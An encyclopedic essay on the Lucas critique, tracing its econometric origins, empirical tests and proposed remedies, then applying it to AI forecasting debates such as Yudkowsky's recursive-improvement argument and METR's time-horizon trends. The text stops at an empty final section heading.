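# The Lucas Critique in AI Forecasting and Evaluation

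## What Lucas argued in 1976, and who had argued it before

The Lucas critique is an argument in economics that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may no longer hold once the policy changes, because the people whose behaviour produced the relationship will change what they do. The American economist Robert Lucas gave the argument its standard form in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He was criticizing the large statistical models that economists then used to compare government policies. AI forecasters can face the same problem when they use a trend recorded under one set of rules and incentives to predict what would happen under another.

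### The Phillips curve

The argument grew out of a dispute about inflation and unemployment. In 1958 A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to British data from 1861 to 1913 in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow adapted it to relate unemployment to price inflation in the United States, and called it a "menu of choice". Later economists often read this as a promise that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, points out that Samuelson and Solow warned in the same pages that policy might shift the curve. He also cites James Forder's view that their influence as promoters of inflation is a later invention.

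Whatever Samuelson and Solow meant about the trade-off, economists who simulated permanently higher inflation with the major econometric models of the time got permanently lower unemployment. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that this could not be right. Workers and firms care about what money buys, so once they expect higher inflation they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate. On this view, inflation lowers unemployment only temporarily, and only when it is unexpected.

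Economists tested for a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment by estimating how much of past inflation passes into current wages and prices. A coefficient of one would mean there was no lasting trade-off, and Robert Gordon's 1970 estimate was 0.45. Thomas Sargent replied in 1971 that the test assumed people form expectations in a particular way. If inflation usually falls back towards its average after a burst, sensible people will expect only part of this year's rise to last, and the coefficient will be below one even if there is no lasting trade-off. Gordon's estimate might have reflected only how inflation had behaved in the sample, in which case it couldn't be used to predict what would happen if a government pushed inflation up and kept it there.

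*Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) reports that Karl Brunner asked Lucas for a survey of the evidence on the Phillips curve for a conference in Rochester in April 1973, and that Lucas presented the critique there. The draft therefore predates the worst of the decade, when American inflation reached 12% in December 1974 and more than 14% in March 1980 while unemployment also climbed. Lucas and Sargent cited the 1970s as proof that the older models had failed only later, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's 1978 conference *After the Phillips Curve*. Economists had used those models in the late 1960s to predict that 4% inflation would go with 4% unemployment. The 1976 paper hardly addresses whether the models failed because expectations changed or because of oil prices and other shocks.

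### The syllogism

Lucas described his whole essay as the elaboration of one syllogism:

1. The equations of an econometric model consist of people's optimal decision rules, for instance how much households spend at a given income.
2. Optimal decision rules vary systematically with the processes people face, such as the way income, prices or taxes move over time.
3. Therefore "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

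A household will save much of a one-off bonus but spend most of a permanent raise. An economist who studies incomes that fluctuate from year to year will therefore estimate a low propensity to spend. The estimate will be accurate for those incomes, but anyone who uses it to predict the effect of a permanent tax cut will underestimate how much households will spend.

The formal version needs only a few symbols. Write y for the present state of the economy, x for the variables that policy and other outside forces set, and ε for random shocks. Standard practice was to estimate

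next state = F(y, x, θ, ε)

where θ is a list of fixed numbers describing behaviour. To compare two policies, an economist fed two different paths of x through the same F with the same θ. Lucas proposed that policy follows a rule, x = G(y, λ, η), in which λ describes the rule and η is noise, and that the rest of the economy follows

next state = F(y, x, θ(λ), ε).

The only difference is that θ(λ) replaces θ. A policy change is now a change in λ, which alters both θ and the path of x. The old method captured the change in x but held θ fixed.

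Economists call a relationship policy-invariant, or structural, if it stays the same when the policy in question changes. A reduced form is a relationship fitted to data without modelling the decisions that produce it. Some reduced forms still hold after a policy change, but a good fit doesn't show which ones. A regime is the rule or set of conditions under which data arose. Data from a single regime have only one λ and therefore one θ, so they can't show that θ depends on λ. Sargent showed in 1976, as Vansteenberghe recounts, that two reduced forms can fit the same data equally well and differ only in which one holds under a new rule.

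The syllogism supports its conclusion only for policies that change some series people care about, so "any change in policy" is a little too strong. It also doesn't establish how much θ changes, which might be very little or by a factor of ten.

### How large the error can be

To show that the problem could be large enough to matter, Lucas worked through the example of the investment tax credit, which refunds firms part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such tax policies in 1967, in work Lucas considered conditional forecasting at its best. They treated every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy equipment now rather than later.

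Suppose a machine costs 1 and the credit is ψ, so the firm pays 1 − ψ. After a year, a fraction δ of the machine has worn out, and the rest is valued at what firms then pay for new machines. If the credit is permanent, they still pay 1 − ψ, which holds down the value of the used machine and removes most of the gain from buying at a discount. If the credit lapses, new machines cost the full 1, and what remains of the firm's machine is valued at that higher price.

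Let q be the probability that the credit will be on next year if it is off now, and p the probability that it will be on next year if it is on now. Lucas assumed that firms know these odds. This is an instance of rational expectations, the assumption that people's expectations match the true probabilities of the process they face. With cost of capital r, switching the credit on then raises the stock of equipment firms want by an amount proportional to

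1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ).

Lucas took r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15 from Hall and Jorgenson's study, which gives the following.

| What firms expect of the credit | q | p | Value of the expression | Effect relative to a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, permanent once offered | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0.2 | 0 | 1.31 | about 4.5 |
| Offered often, always brief | 1 | 0 | 1.99 | about 7 |

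The same credit can have seven times the effect depending on what firms expect to happen next year. Lucas presented these as order-of-magnitude figures. They assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected more realistic delays to lower the 4.5 somewhat. He also declined to estimate the effect of the actual 1962 credit, because that would have required knowing what rule firms believed the government was following, and the policy was too new for anyone to infer one.

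Hall and Jorgenson's method would have made a temporary credit look several times weaker than it was. People usually associate the critique with the opposite error, overestimating a policy's effect, but the syllogism does not imply that policies have smaller effects than predicted.

### Why the trade-off vanishes

For the Phillips curve, Lucas built a small model of supply in which sellers work in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. When a seller gets a higher price than expected, it can't tell whether demand for its own product has risen, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices have risen, which is not. Its best guess is to attribute part of the surprise to each. If relative prices vary a lot and the general level is steady, most of the surprise probably concerns the seller's own market.

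Call the variance of relative prices τ² and the variance of the general price level around its expected value σ². The share of a price surprise that sellers attribute to their own market is h = τ²/(σ² + τ²). Averaging over markets gives

output = normal output + hβ × (actual price level − expected price level)

where β measures how willing sellers are to shift production between periods. Now let inflation fluctuate at random around an average of π, which sellers know. The expected price level is last period's level plus π, and the equation becomes

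output = normal output + hβ × inflation − hβπ.

While π and σ² stay roughly constant, the last term looks like an ordinary intercept, and an economist who fits the equation finds a stable trade-off with slope hβ. If hβ is 0.5 and average inflation is 2%, the fitted equation is output = normal output + 0.5 × inflation − 1. A government that treats this as a trade-off it can exploit and raises average inflation to 6% expects output 2% above normal. But sellers come to expect 6% inflation, the intercept moves from −1 to −3, and average output stays where it was. The slope is still 0.5, so the error comes entirely from the intercept, which the economist had no reason to suspect.

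More erratic demand policy does change the slope. It raises σ² and lowers h, because sellers learn to attribute price surprises to general inflation. If σ² rises from equal to τ² to three times τ², h falls from one half to one quarter, and the trade-off becomes half as steep. A government that tries to exploit the curve with frequent surprises therefore weakens the trade-off. Lucas had already tested this implication across countries in 1973.

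The model also shows how Gordon's kind of test can give the wrong answer. If inflation is persistent, with each year's rate carrying over a fraction ρ into the next, an economist will find lagged effects, and the usual calculation of the "long-run" trade-off will give hβ(1 − ρ) instead of the model's true value of zero.

In *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post on his blog Uneasy Money, David Glasner objects that this example is rigged. Lucas assumes a single good, so the only possible mistake is misjudging the general price level, and he doesn't ask whether sellers who earn more in one market then spend more in others. One case where a proposition holds doesn't prove it, and Glasner thinks it conceivable that equilibrium output would depend on the average price level in a richer model. His objection seems right, but it weakens the claim that steady inflation never affects output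 more than it weakens the syllogism. For the syllogism, it is enough that a well-fitting curve gives the wrong policy answer in one coherent economy, because that shows good fit is no guarantee.

### The limits Lucas set

Lucas accepted the models as short-term forecasting tools and expected them to improve. But he noted that forecasters didn't treat θ as fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, kept re-estimating their equations, and adjusted the intercepts when recent errors were all in the same direction. He likened this to a method by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott that assumes θ changes by a random amount each period. Economists call such movement in fitted coefficients parameter drift. A forecaster who tracks the drift can predict the next few quarters well, even though uncertainty about the distant future grows without bound. So a good forecasting record is no evidence that the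 same model can rank policies.

The critique sometimes applies to short-term forecasts too. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households will draw on savings to keep up their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend will jump immediately.

Lucas attributed only some of the drift in the equations to policy. In a footnote he acknowledged that technological change also shifts them, and that a random walk probably describes those shifts well. A fitted relationship can therefore break down even when no one has responded to a policy.

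Lucas thought that if a government changes its rule openly, and people understand the new rule, economists have some hope of estimating θ(λ) from past data and working out the response. People and the forecaster must share roughly the same view of what is coming, though people don't have to guess the government's intentions. He saw no such hope for unannounced, improvised measures, with his own methods or anyone else's. He agreed that governments can fool some people for some time, but answered that nobody knows how to predict behaviour in that case, so it doesn't support using the old equations. He claimed that only the effects of rules can be studied quantitatively, and said he had not shown rules to be better than discretion.

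### Autonomy before 1976

Lucas said that nearly everything in his 1976 essay was already implicit in the work of Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman. He traced his view of conditional forecasting to Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) and, in modern form, to Muth, who introduced rational expectations in 1961. He used Friedman's 1957 theory of consumption, in which households spend according to their long-run income, as one of his worked examples. Olesen (2016), in *The Lucas Critique*, finds much of the argument in Keynes, and Glasner credits Friedrich Hayek with anticipating it in 1975.

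The closest precedent is a 1938 memorandum by the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, a founder of econometrics, on Jan Tinbergen's statistical study of business cycles for the League of Nations. Frisch called an equation autonomous to the extent that it still holds when other parts of the system change. He argued that Tinbergen's equations were only "coflux" relations, which recorded how variables had moved together while a whole set of deeper relations held. They therefore couldn't refute economic theory, he argued, even where they conflicted with it. The memorandum arrived after the conference it was meant for and remained unpublished until 1995.

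Frisch's idea reached a wider audience through *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), by his compatriot Trygve Haavelmo. Hoover (2012) notes in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought* that many regard this work as the founding document of modern econometrics. Its chapter on *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* contains the best-known illustration of the idea. If we record a car's top speed at each throttle position on a flat, dry road, the results may be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But they don't explain how the car works, and they may stop holding as soon as any part of the engine changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have far more autonomy because they hold whatever happens to the engine.

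Haavelmo defined a relation's degree of autonomy as the share of conceivable economies in which it would hold. He distinguished this from how long the relation has lasted. A relation with very little autonomy can persist for years if the changes that would break it don't occur.

His second example is nearly the Lucas critique. Suppose that whenever firms borrow more than households deposit, the extra credit pushes up prices and banks raise their interest rate to protect their liquidity. Interest rates and prices will then rise together, and a line fitted to them will slope upwards. But in the same model, a higher rate discourages borrowing and holds prices down. The line slopes upwards only because banks follow that rule, so it can't be used to judge what a different interest policy would do.

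Lucas's argument goes further than this. Haavelmo's households and firms obey the same equations before and after the change. Only the fitted line stops holding, because one of the relations behind it was the banks' own rule, and an economist can get the right answer by going back to the equations for saving and investment. By Lucas's argument, those equations can change too. Haavelmo's saving equation uses the current rate of price change, with a fixed coefficient, to stand for what savers expect. If a new bank policy made inflation die out faster, a rise in prices this year would imply something different about next year, and the coefficient would change. Haavelmo would probably not have been surprised. He wrote that autonomy is relative, that any system might follow from a more basic one, and that finding autonomous relations is an art for which there is no formal method.

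The idea also appeared in work at the Cowles Commission, the American research group that developed methods for estimating systems of economic equations. In a 1953 Cowles volume, Jacob Marschak wrote that a government predicting the effects of its decisions has to allow for changes in structure, including those it causes itself. His practical maxim was that a policy question may need only certain combinations of structural parameters, which are often easier to estimate than each one separately. In 1956 Tinbergen distinguished between quantitative policy, which changes instruments within a given structure, and qualitative policy, which changes the structure. Lucas cited both men, but Goutsmedt and colleagues show that neither thought the problem pressing. Marschak expected few policies to alter the structure, and Tinbergen considered such changes infrequent and their numerical analysis premature.

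Economists were still discussing autonomy in the 1960s. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records one speaker, apparently Haavelmo, saying that what links past data to "a new economic regime" may be an underlying parameter rather than the average value of y for a given x. The term later faded, and Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, connects its disappearance from textbooks with the habit of treating a theorist's model as the correct structural model. A modeler who assumes that theory has already supplied the structure has no reason to ask how much of it would survive a change.

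Marschak and Tinbergen already knew that fitted relationships can fail when policy changes, but they treated such a shift in structure as the exception. Lucas argued that a change in a policy rule should normally produce one, because behaviour depends on what people expect and their expectations depend on the rule. By assuming rational expectations, he could also calculate the shift, as he did for the tax credit. Goutsmedt and colleagues think the paper owed much of its success to readers treating the critique, rational expectations and an explanation of the 1970s as a single thing. These ideas can be separated, however. Franco Modigliani, one of the leading Keynesian model-builders, accepted that policy can change the structure of the economy but rejected the way Lucas and his allies modelled expectations.

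## How often the critique holds in practice, and the remedies proposed

Lucas showed that a fitted relationship can shift when policy changes. How much it shifts depends on how far the policy rule moved and how sensitive people's behaviour is to the rule, and either may be small. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, raise the possibility that people extrapolate from the past and will keep doing so under the new rule, in which case an equation built on past values will hold. Lucas and Sargent themselves wrote in 1981 that whether a particular model is structural is an empirical matter.

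### Superexogeneity and how to test it

In 1983 Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined the condition that the older models needed. Suppose an equation uses the interest rate to explain how much money households hold. The interest rate is superexogenous for that equation if the coefficients stay fixed when the process generating the interest rate changes. In Lucas's notation, θ does not depend on λ over the range of rules in question. The full definition also requires that economists lose no information by estimating the coefficients without modelling that process.

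To run the test, the economist first models the interest rate alone and looks for dates when its average, persistence or volatility changed, then checks whether the money equation broke at the same dates. *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* (Hendry and Santos, 2008) automated the procedure. A program marks individual observations that the interest rate equation can't explain and adds the markers to the money equation. If the markers help to explain money holdings, the money equation's coefficients probably weren't invariant. If the interest rate's process changed and the money equation didn't, the critique fails for that equation and that change.

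A superexogeneity test can check only changes that have already happened. Engle, Hendry and Richard wrote, in a passage Vansteenberghe quotes, that for all other changes superexogeneity "must remain a conjecture until refuted". An equation that held through several moderate changes in interest rate policy could still break under a policy nobody has tried. Passing the test also means only that the economist found no break, which is weak evidence if the test usually misses real breaks.

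### What the tests found

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, sorted every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper by the evidence it offered. They found virtually none that supported the critique empirically. British money demand passed their superexogeneity tests, and they pointed to many other relationships that had passed similar tests.

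Those relationships may have passed the superexogeneity test because the test is weak rather than because they were stable. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) ran the test on data from an artificial economy in which he could verify that the critique mattered. The test failed to detect the problem in small samples. Macroeconomists rarely have large samples, so the passing results that Ericsson and Irons found are weaker evidence of stability than they appear.

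*Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002; journal version 2005) also used simulation but reached a different conclusion. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's model tracked actual economies poorly and described policy in terms of the money supply. He simulated estimated models of the American economy under estimated changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour. By one set of estimates, the Fed eventually raised interest rates by 0.86 percentage points for each extra point of expected inflation before late 1979, and by 2.62 points afterwards.

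Rudebusch generated 120 quarters of data under an early rule and 120 under a later one, then fitted a model that used only past values. He did this 5,000 times for each combination of rules and model. Each time he ran a Chow test, which measures how much better an equation fits when its coefficients can differ between the two halves of the data. He set the test to report a break in 5% of samples that had none. It found breaks at the following rates for the pair of rules just described.

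| How far people look ahead | Output equation | Inflation equation | Output equation if spending is about twice as sensitive to interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, so no true break | 5.0% | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| Modestly | 8.8% | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| A great deal | 15.8% | 13.4% | 22.4% |
| Implausibly far | 7.5% | 4.8% | 11.7% |

A researcher with sixty years of data would usually have missed the change. Across all the forward-looking cases with normal interest sensitivity, the median detection rate was 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate. With the higher sensitivity and a different pair of rules, the highest detection rate was 45%.

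Rudebusch attributed the result to the small difference in average coefficients between rules, rather than to the test. Similar tests do detect breaks in the Fed's rule and in several supposedly structural models. But his numbers leave some room to dispute that the difference was small. In the model where people look ahead a great deal, the coefficients on past inflation summed to 0.90 under the early rule and 0.73 under the later one. If output is held fixed, the inflation that follows a one-point shock, summed over all quarters, is 1/(1 − 0.90), or 10 points, under the early rule and 3.7 points under the later one. Rudebusch's simulations of the whole model do show similar responses under all the rules, but a central bank that wanted to know how long inflation would last might still care about the difference.

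His design also excludes two effects that could be large. He left constants out of the equations, so his results could not show the effect of a change in the Fed's inflation target, which he called obvious. In Lucas's Phillips curve example, the intercept accounted for the entire error from higher average inflation. His method also requires a stable economy, so he raised the early rule's response to inflation from 0.86 to 1.1. If the central bank responds less than one for one, higher inflation can lower the real interest rate, which raises inflation further.

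Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, kept the early response to inflation weak, at 0.4. In their model, many paths of expectations are consistent with a weak response, and switching to a tougher rule shrinks the unexplained fluctuations as well as changing the coefficients. Standard stability tests assume that these fluctuations are the same size before and after the switch, which makes the tests less likely to find a break. Once Lubik and Surico allowed for the difference, they found breaks in both simulated and actual American data. This is probably the best evidence that the earlier tests missed real breaks, although it concerns the Fed's turn against inflation around 1980, an unusually large change in policy.

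Estrella and Fuhrer tested equations for output and inflation on American data from 1966 to 1997, splitting the sample at known changes in the Fed's leadership and procedures. Their backward-looking model used only past values. Their forward-looking models, which economists had derived from optimizing behaviour, were supposed to stay stable when policy changed. For a split in late 1979, the probability of differences at least as large as those observed, if the model's parameters had not changed, was 0.35 for the backward-looking model, 0.0015 for a forward-looking model with persistent shocks, and below one in a trillion for the simplest forward-looking model.

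The simplest model was poor to begin with. Its inflation predictions were negatively correlated with actual inflation even in the data used to estimate it, and only its intercepts had shifted significantly. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely break date instead of specifying it in advance, the backward-looking model failed the stability test too (p = 0.019). Their results show that deriving an equation from optimizing behaviour doesn't make it stable, but not that reduced forms are safe.

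### Other reasons why relationships and forecasts fail

The estimated Phillips curve has become flatter in recent decades. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued in 2020 that successful monetary policy can produce this result. If a central bank cools the economy whenever strong demand threatens to raise inflation, the data will contain few episodes of high demand and high inflation together. The remaining inflation comes largely from cost increases, which tend to coincide with weak output. The fitted slope therefore falls even if firms set prices as before.

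Vansteenberghe treats this as the Lucas critique observed in practice. The reduced form does depend on the policy rule, and a government that overheated the economy because the curve looked flat would get more inflation than the curve predicted. But the mechanism is closer to Haavelmo's example of the banks than to Lucas's argument, and a flatter fitted curve doesn't show whether households and firms changed their decision rules.

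Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, argues that most forecast failures have nothing to do with the critique. His reasoning is easiest to see in an equation for a variable y that tends to return to a mean m:

next y − m = a(y − m) + shock.

If the mean rises by Δ and the forecaster doesn't notice, every one-step forecast will be too low by (1 − a)Δ on average. If a changes to a* instead, the forecast misses by (a* − a)(y − m), which averages out to zero. A change in how variables respond to one another can therefore go unnoticed, whereas a shift in means makes forecasts badly wrong.

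Hendry demonstrated the second problem by simulating a two-variable economy for 120 periods and reversing the signs of three of its four response coefficients halfway through. The stability test detected the change less than 25% of the time. A model fitted to the whole sample gave the wrong sign for some responses, so policy advice based on it would have been misleading.

Hendry's distinction is useful, but it is based on the statistical form of a failure, and the critique is about the cause. An oil shock can shift average inflation, and so can a government that adopts a higher inflation target. His argument does establish that a bad forecast needn't mean that behaviour changed, and that a good one doesn't show that the coefficients needed for policy held steady. Hendry also suggests that sensible people adopt simple forecasting rules that adapt to shifts in the mean, and that they keep these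 rules when policy changes. If they do, the critique loses its force, but his simulation doesn't test this hypothesis about how people form expectations.

### Modelling the decisions themselves

Lucas's preferred remedy was to model the decisions behind the data. Economists now usually do this with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead, random shocks disturb their plans, and all markets are solved together. The modeler assumes that deep parameters, such as households' patience or the technology firms use, do not change with policy. To evaluate a new rule, the economist puts it into the model and solves again for everyone's decisions. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, stresses that more data from the old regime can't replace solving the model again, because today's decisions depend on the whole future rule.

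The main objection is that the deep parameters may themselves drift. Many DSGE models assume that a firm has the same chance of being able to change its price in every quarter, regardless of inflation. Real firms presumably change prices more often when inflation is high. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez fitted such a model to American data, letting its parameters vary over time, and found that those governing price and wage setting moved with inflation. If firms do adjust their pricing in this way, modelers have treated a decision as a constant, which is the mistake Lucas found in the older models. Goutsmedt and colleagues note that economists still dispute whether these pricing assumptions, and similar ones about long-term wage contracts, are policy-invariant.

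Christopher Sims had a more basic objection to structural models. To separate cause from effect, modelers have to make assumptions, such as that one variable does not directly affect another. In 1980 Sims called many of these identifying restrictions incredible. He proposed vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from past values of all the variables and impose much less theory. The obvious reply is that a vector autoregression is a reduced form, so it is open to Lucas's argument.

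### Staying close to what people expect

Sims took up that problem in 1982. In Rudebusch's summary, he thought Lucas's thought experiment unrealistic because it assumes people treat the current rule as permanent, even though governments change their rules. People who understand this will assign probabilities to a range of possible rules. An apparent change of regime may then be just another draw from that distribution, and past data will already reflect how people respond to such draws. This seems a fair description of most interest rate decisions, but it is much less plausible for a policy that few people had considered possible.

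In 2003 Eric Leeper and Tao Zha used a similar idea to defend reduced forms for "modest" interventions, those small enough that people don't conclude the rule has changed. An economist can then treat the policy as a short series of surprises and estimate its effects from past responses to surprises. But policymakers often want to know about bigger moves. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculated the path for American interest rates that best met their goals over eight quarters from the start of 2006. It required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and they acknowledge that people would be unlikely to keep being surprised.

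Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proposed a way around the critique in 2023. Suppose households and firms care about a policy rule only because it affects the interest rates they expect. Then a rate change today, combined with suitable news about rates in later quarters, can produce the same expected path as a new rule, and people should respond as if the rule had changed. Economists using this method need reliable estimates of how the economy responded to several distinct policy shocks, including news about future policy, but they don't need a complete model of households and firms. Kitagawa and Martinalli describe the resulting counterfactuals as robust to the Lucas critique for a large class of linear models.

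The method's need for several shocks is also its main weakness, because economists can measure only a few. Kitagawa and Martinalli had three for their eight-quarter path, so they could control expectations at only some horizons. The method depends on linearity too. In Lucas's supply model, more erratic demand policy changes the slope of the trade-off, and no combination of past surprises and announcements would reproduce that change.

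### A transformer trained on simulated economies

Alternatively, a flexible enough statistical model might be able to learn the structure from data. In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, the economics bloggers arpitrage and Imas tried this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. They simulated a small DSGE economy with slow-moving prices and trained the network to predict output, inflation and the interest rate one period ahead. They then tested it with parameter values, including a policy regime, that were not in its training data.

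Over 50 periods the network's forecasts nearly matched the true values, though they slightly underestimated the largest swings. The network was worse at tracing the effects of a single shock. It usually got the direction and rough size of the first effect right, but the predicted paths oscillated, overshot and sometimes switched sign. A linear reduced form had about ten times the network's mean squared forecast error and greatly overestimated the effects of shocks.

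arpitrage and Imas later acknowledged that the comparison was uneven because the network had received the economy's parameters and the current shocks as inputs, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. They then trained another network on the observable variables alone, and it clearly outperformed a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating hidden conditions from observed data. But for that test they reported only the network's forecast errors, not how well it traced the effects of a shock.

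Xu set a harder task by training transformers and other models on data from a single policy and testing them under another. Under the original policy, normalized prediction errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08. When a new government spending rule moved the economy into conditions absent from the training data, the transformer's error was 2.9, compared with 0.69 for a simple linear model. But when a central bank in another simulated economy doubled its response to inflation, the transformer's error was only 0.19. The stronger response kept the economy within a narrower range of conditions, most of which were in the training data.

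This pattern suggests that the largest errors came mainly from extrapolating to unfamiliar conditions. The problem Lucas described can also arise in familiar conditions, because a new rule may change how people act in the same circumstances. The central bank example comes closer to isolating that effect, and the effect was modest there, much as Rudebusch found with older methods.

Xu reduced the transformer's error on the spending rule from 2.9 to 0.30 by training it on simulated data from many policies. But the test policies fell within the range covered by that training, and the simulator was by construction the true model of the economy. For a real economy, someone would first have to build a simulator that correctly predicts how people respond to policies they have never faced.

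## AI trend lines and forecasts of what an AI policy would do

Many forecasters extend trend lines because nobody has a trusted simulator of how AI research responds to new conditions. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used the Lucas critique to argue against this practice. He wanted to know how fast AI would improve once AI systems did the work of improving it. His main example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every 18 months to two years.

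### Moore's law with faster engineers

The futurist Ray Kurzweil had drawn a chart in which computing power kept growing at its usual pace even as $1,000 computers went from matching a human brain to being a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky thought this made little sense. The rate at which chips improve depends on how fast engineers work and how hard the problem is, and the historical trend shows only the combined result. If the engineers ran on computers, each new generation of chips would make them faster.

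Taken literally, the argument implies an explosion. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. For a continuous version, let x be the research time the engineers have experienced, and let computer speed be eˣ. Human engineers experience time at a constant rate, so speed grows exponentially. Engineers who run on the chips experience time at the speed of the chips:

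dx/dt = eˣ, so speed = 1/(c − t)

which goes to infinity when t reaches the constant c.

Yudkowsky didn't endorse these numbers. He claimed only that progress should beat the old trend. For the old pace to continue, chips would have to become harder to build just as AI took over the work, and by exactly enough to cancel the speedup. One weakness of this argument is that engineers already used ever faster computers to design chips, so the historical trend includes some of this feedback. Faster thinking also helps only to the extent that progress is limited by thinking rather than by building factories or waiting for experiments.

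Yudkowsky's main opponent was the economist Robin Hanson, who favoured the "outside view", which means predicting from comparable past cases instead of from the details of the present one. Hanson counted about four earlier jumps to a faster mode of growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and inferred that the next mode would have a doubling time of a week to a month. In 2008 he had warned that new abstractions are easy to invent and should first prove useful on familiar cases. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things", he wrote. Nobody had measured anything like Yudkowsky's curve of how hard chips are to improve.

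Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works for Christmas shopping because this year's shopping resembles last year's. For AI, he said, everyone chose a different comparison, and he saw no way to decide between them. He also complained that Hanson's model of an economy of copied human minds left out faster and better-designed minds. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean it is negligible.

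Economists' trouble with supposedly deep parameters gives Hanson's warning some support and is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's curve. But it gives little reason to expect Moore's law to hold with different engineers.

Yudkowsky was also stretching Lucas's argument, which concerns changes in policy and in people's expectations of it. In Yudkowsky's case, the change is in who does the research. Haavelmo's car is a closer precedent, because changing who does the research is like replacing part of the engine. In a footnote closer to Lucas's argument, Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have set its research spending to match what the industry expected of Moore's law. If so, the smooth trend partly reflected those expectations.

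### Why the time horizon trend sped up

The evaluation organization METR has since produced a trend that can be used to test the argument. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's tasks mostly involve software. METR (2026) wrote in an update that its original data, published in March 2025, showed the longest horizon doubling about every 7 months from 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026.

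The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At the old pace it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. The horizon grew faster than the old trend, as Yudkowsky predicted, though not necessarily for the reason he gave.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August, so the acceleration began when AI systems presumably contributed much less to research than they do now. The rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers, is a likelier cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecast that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027 once this training took up a sizeable share of computing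 budgets, presumably because it could then grow no faster than the budgets. A new training method is a form of the technological drift that Lucas treated separately from policy.

Measurement problems probably explain little of the change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. That easy stretch lies below the horizons of 2025, so it made earlier progress look faster and can't explain the later acceleration. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Stronger people may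 have attempted the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

The best evidence for Yudkowsky's mechanism is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The corresponding figure for models from all developers was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

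Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data on public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's model Mythos arrived, with no change in the rate before or after. He thinks only adding unreleased models rules this out. If METR is right, a forecaster who held the old rate fixed in 2025 made the mistake Yudkowsky described.

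Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to be working for AI progress to double in pace. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding them, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to be working 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation resembles Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings and shares their weakness, because each step assumes that the relation between research effort and progress does not change.

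### Extending the line anyway

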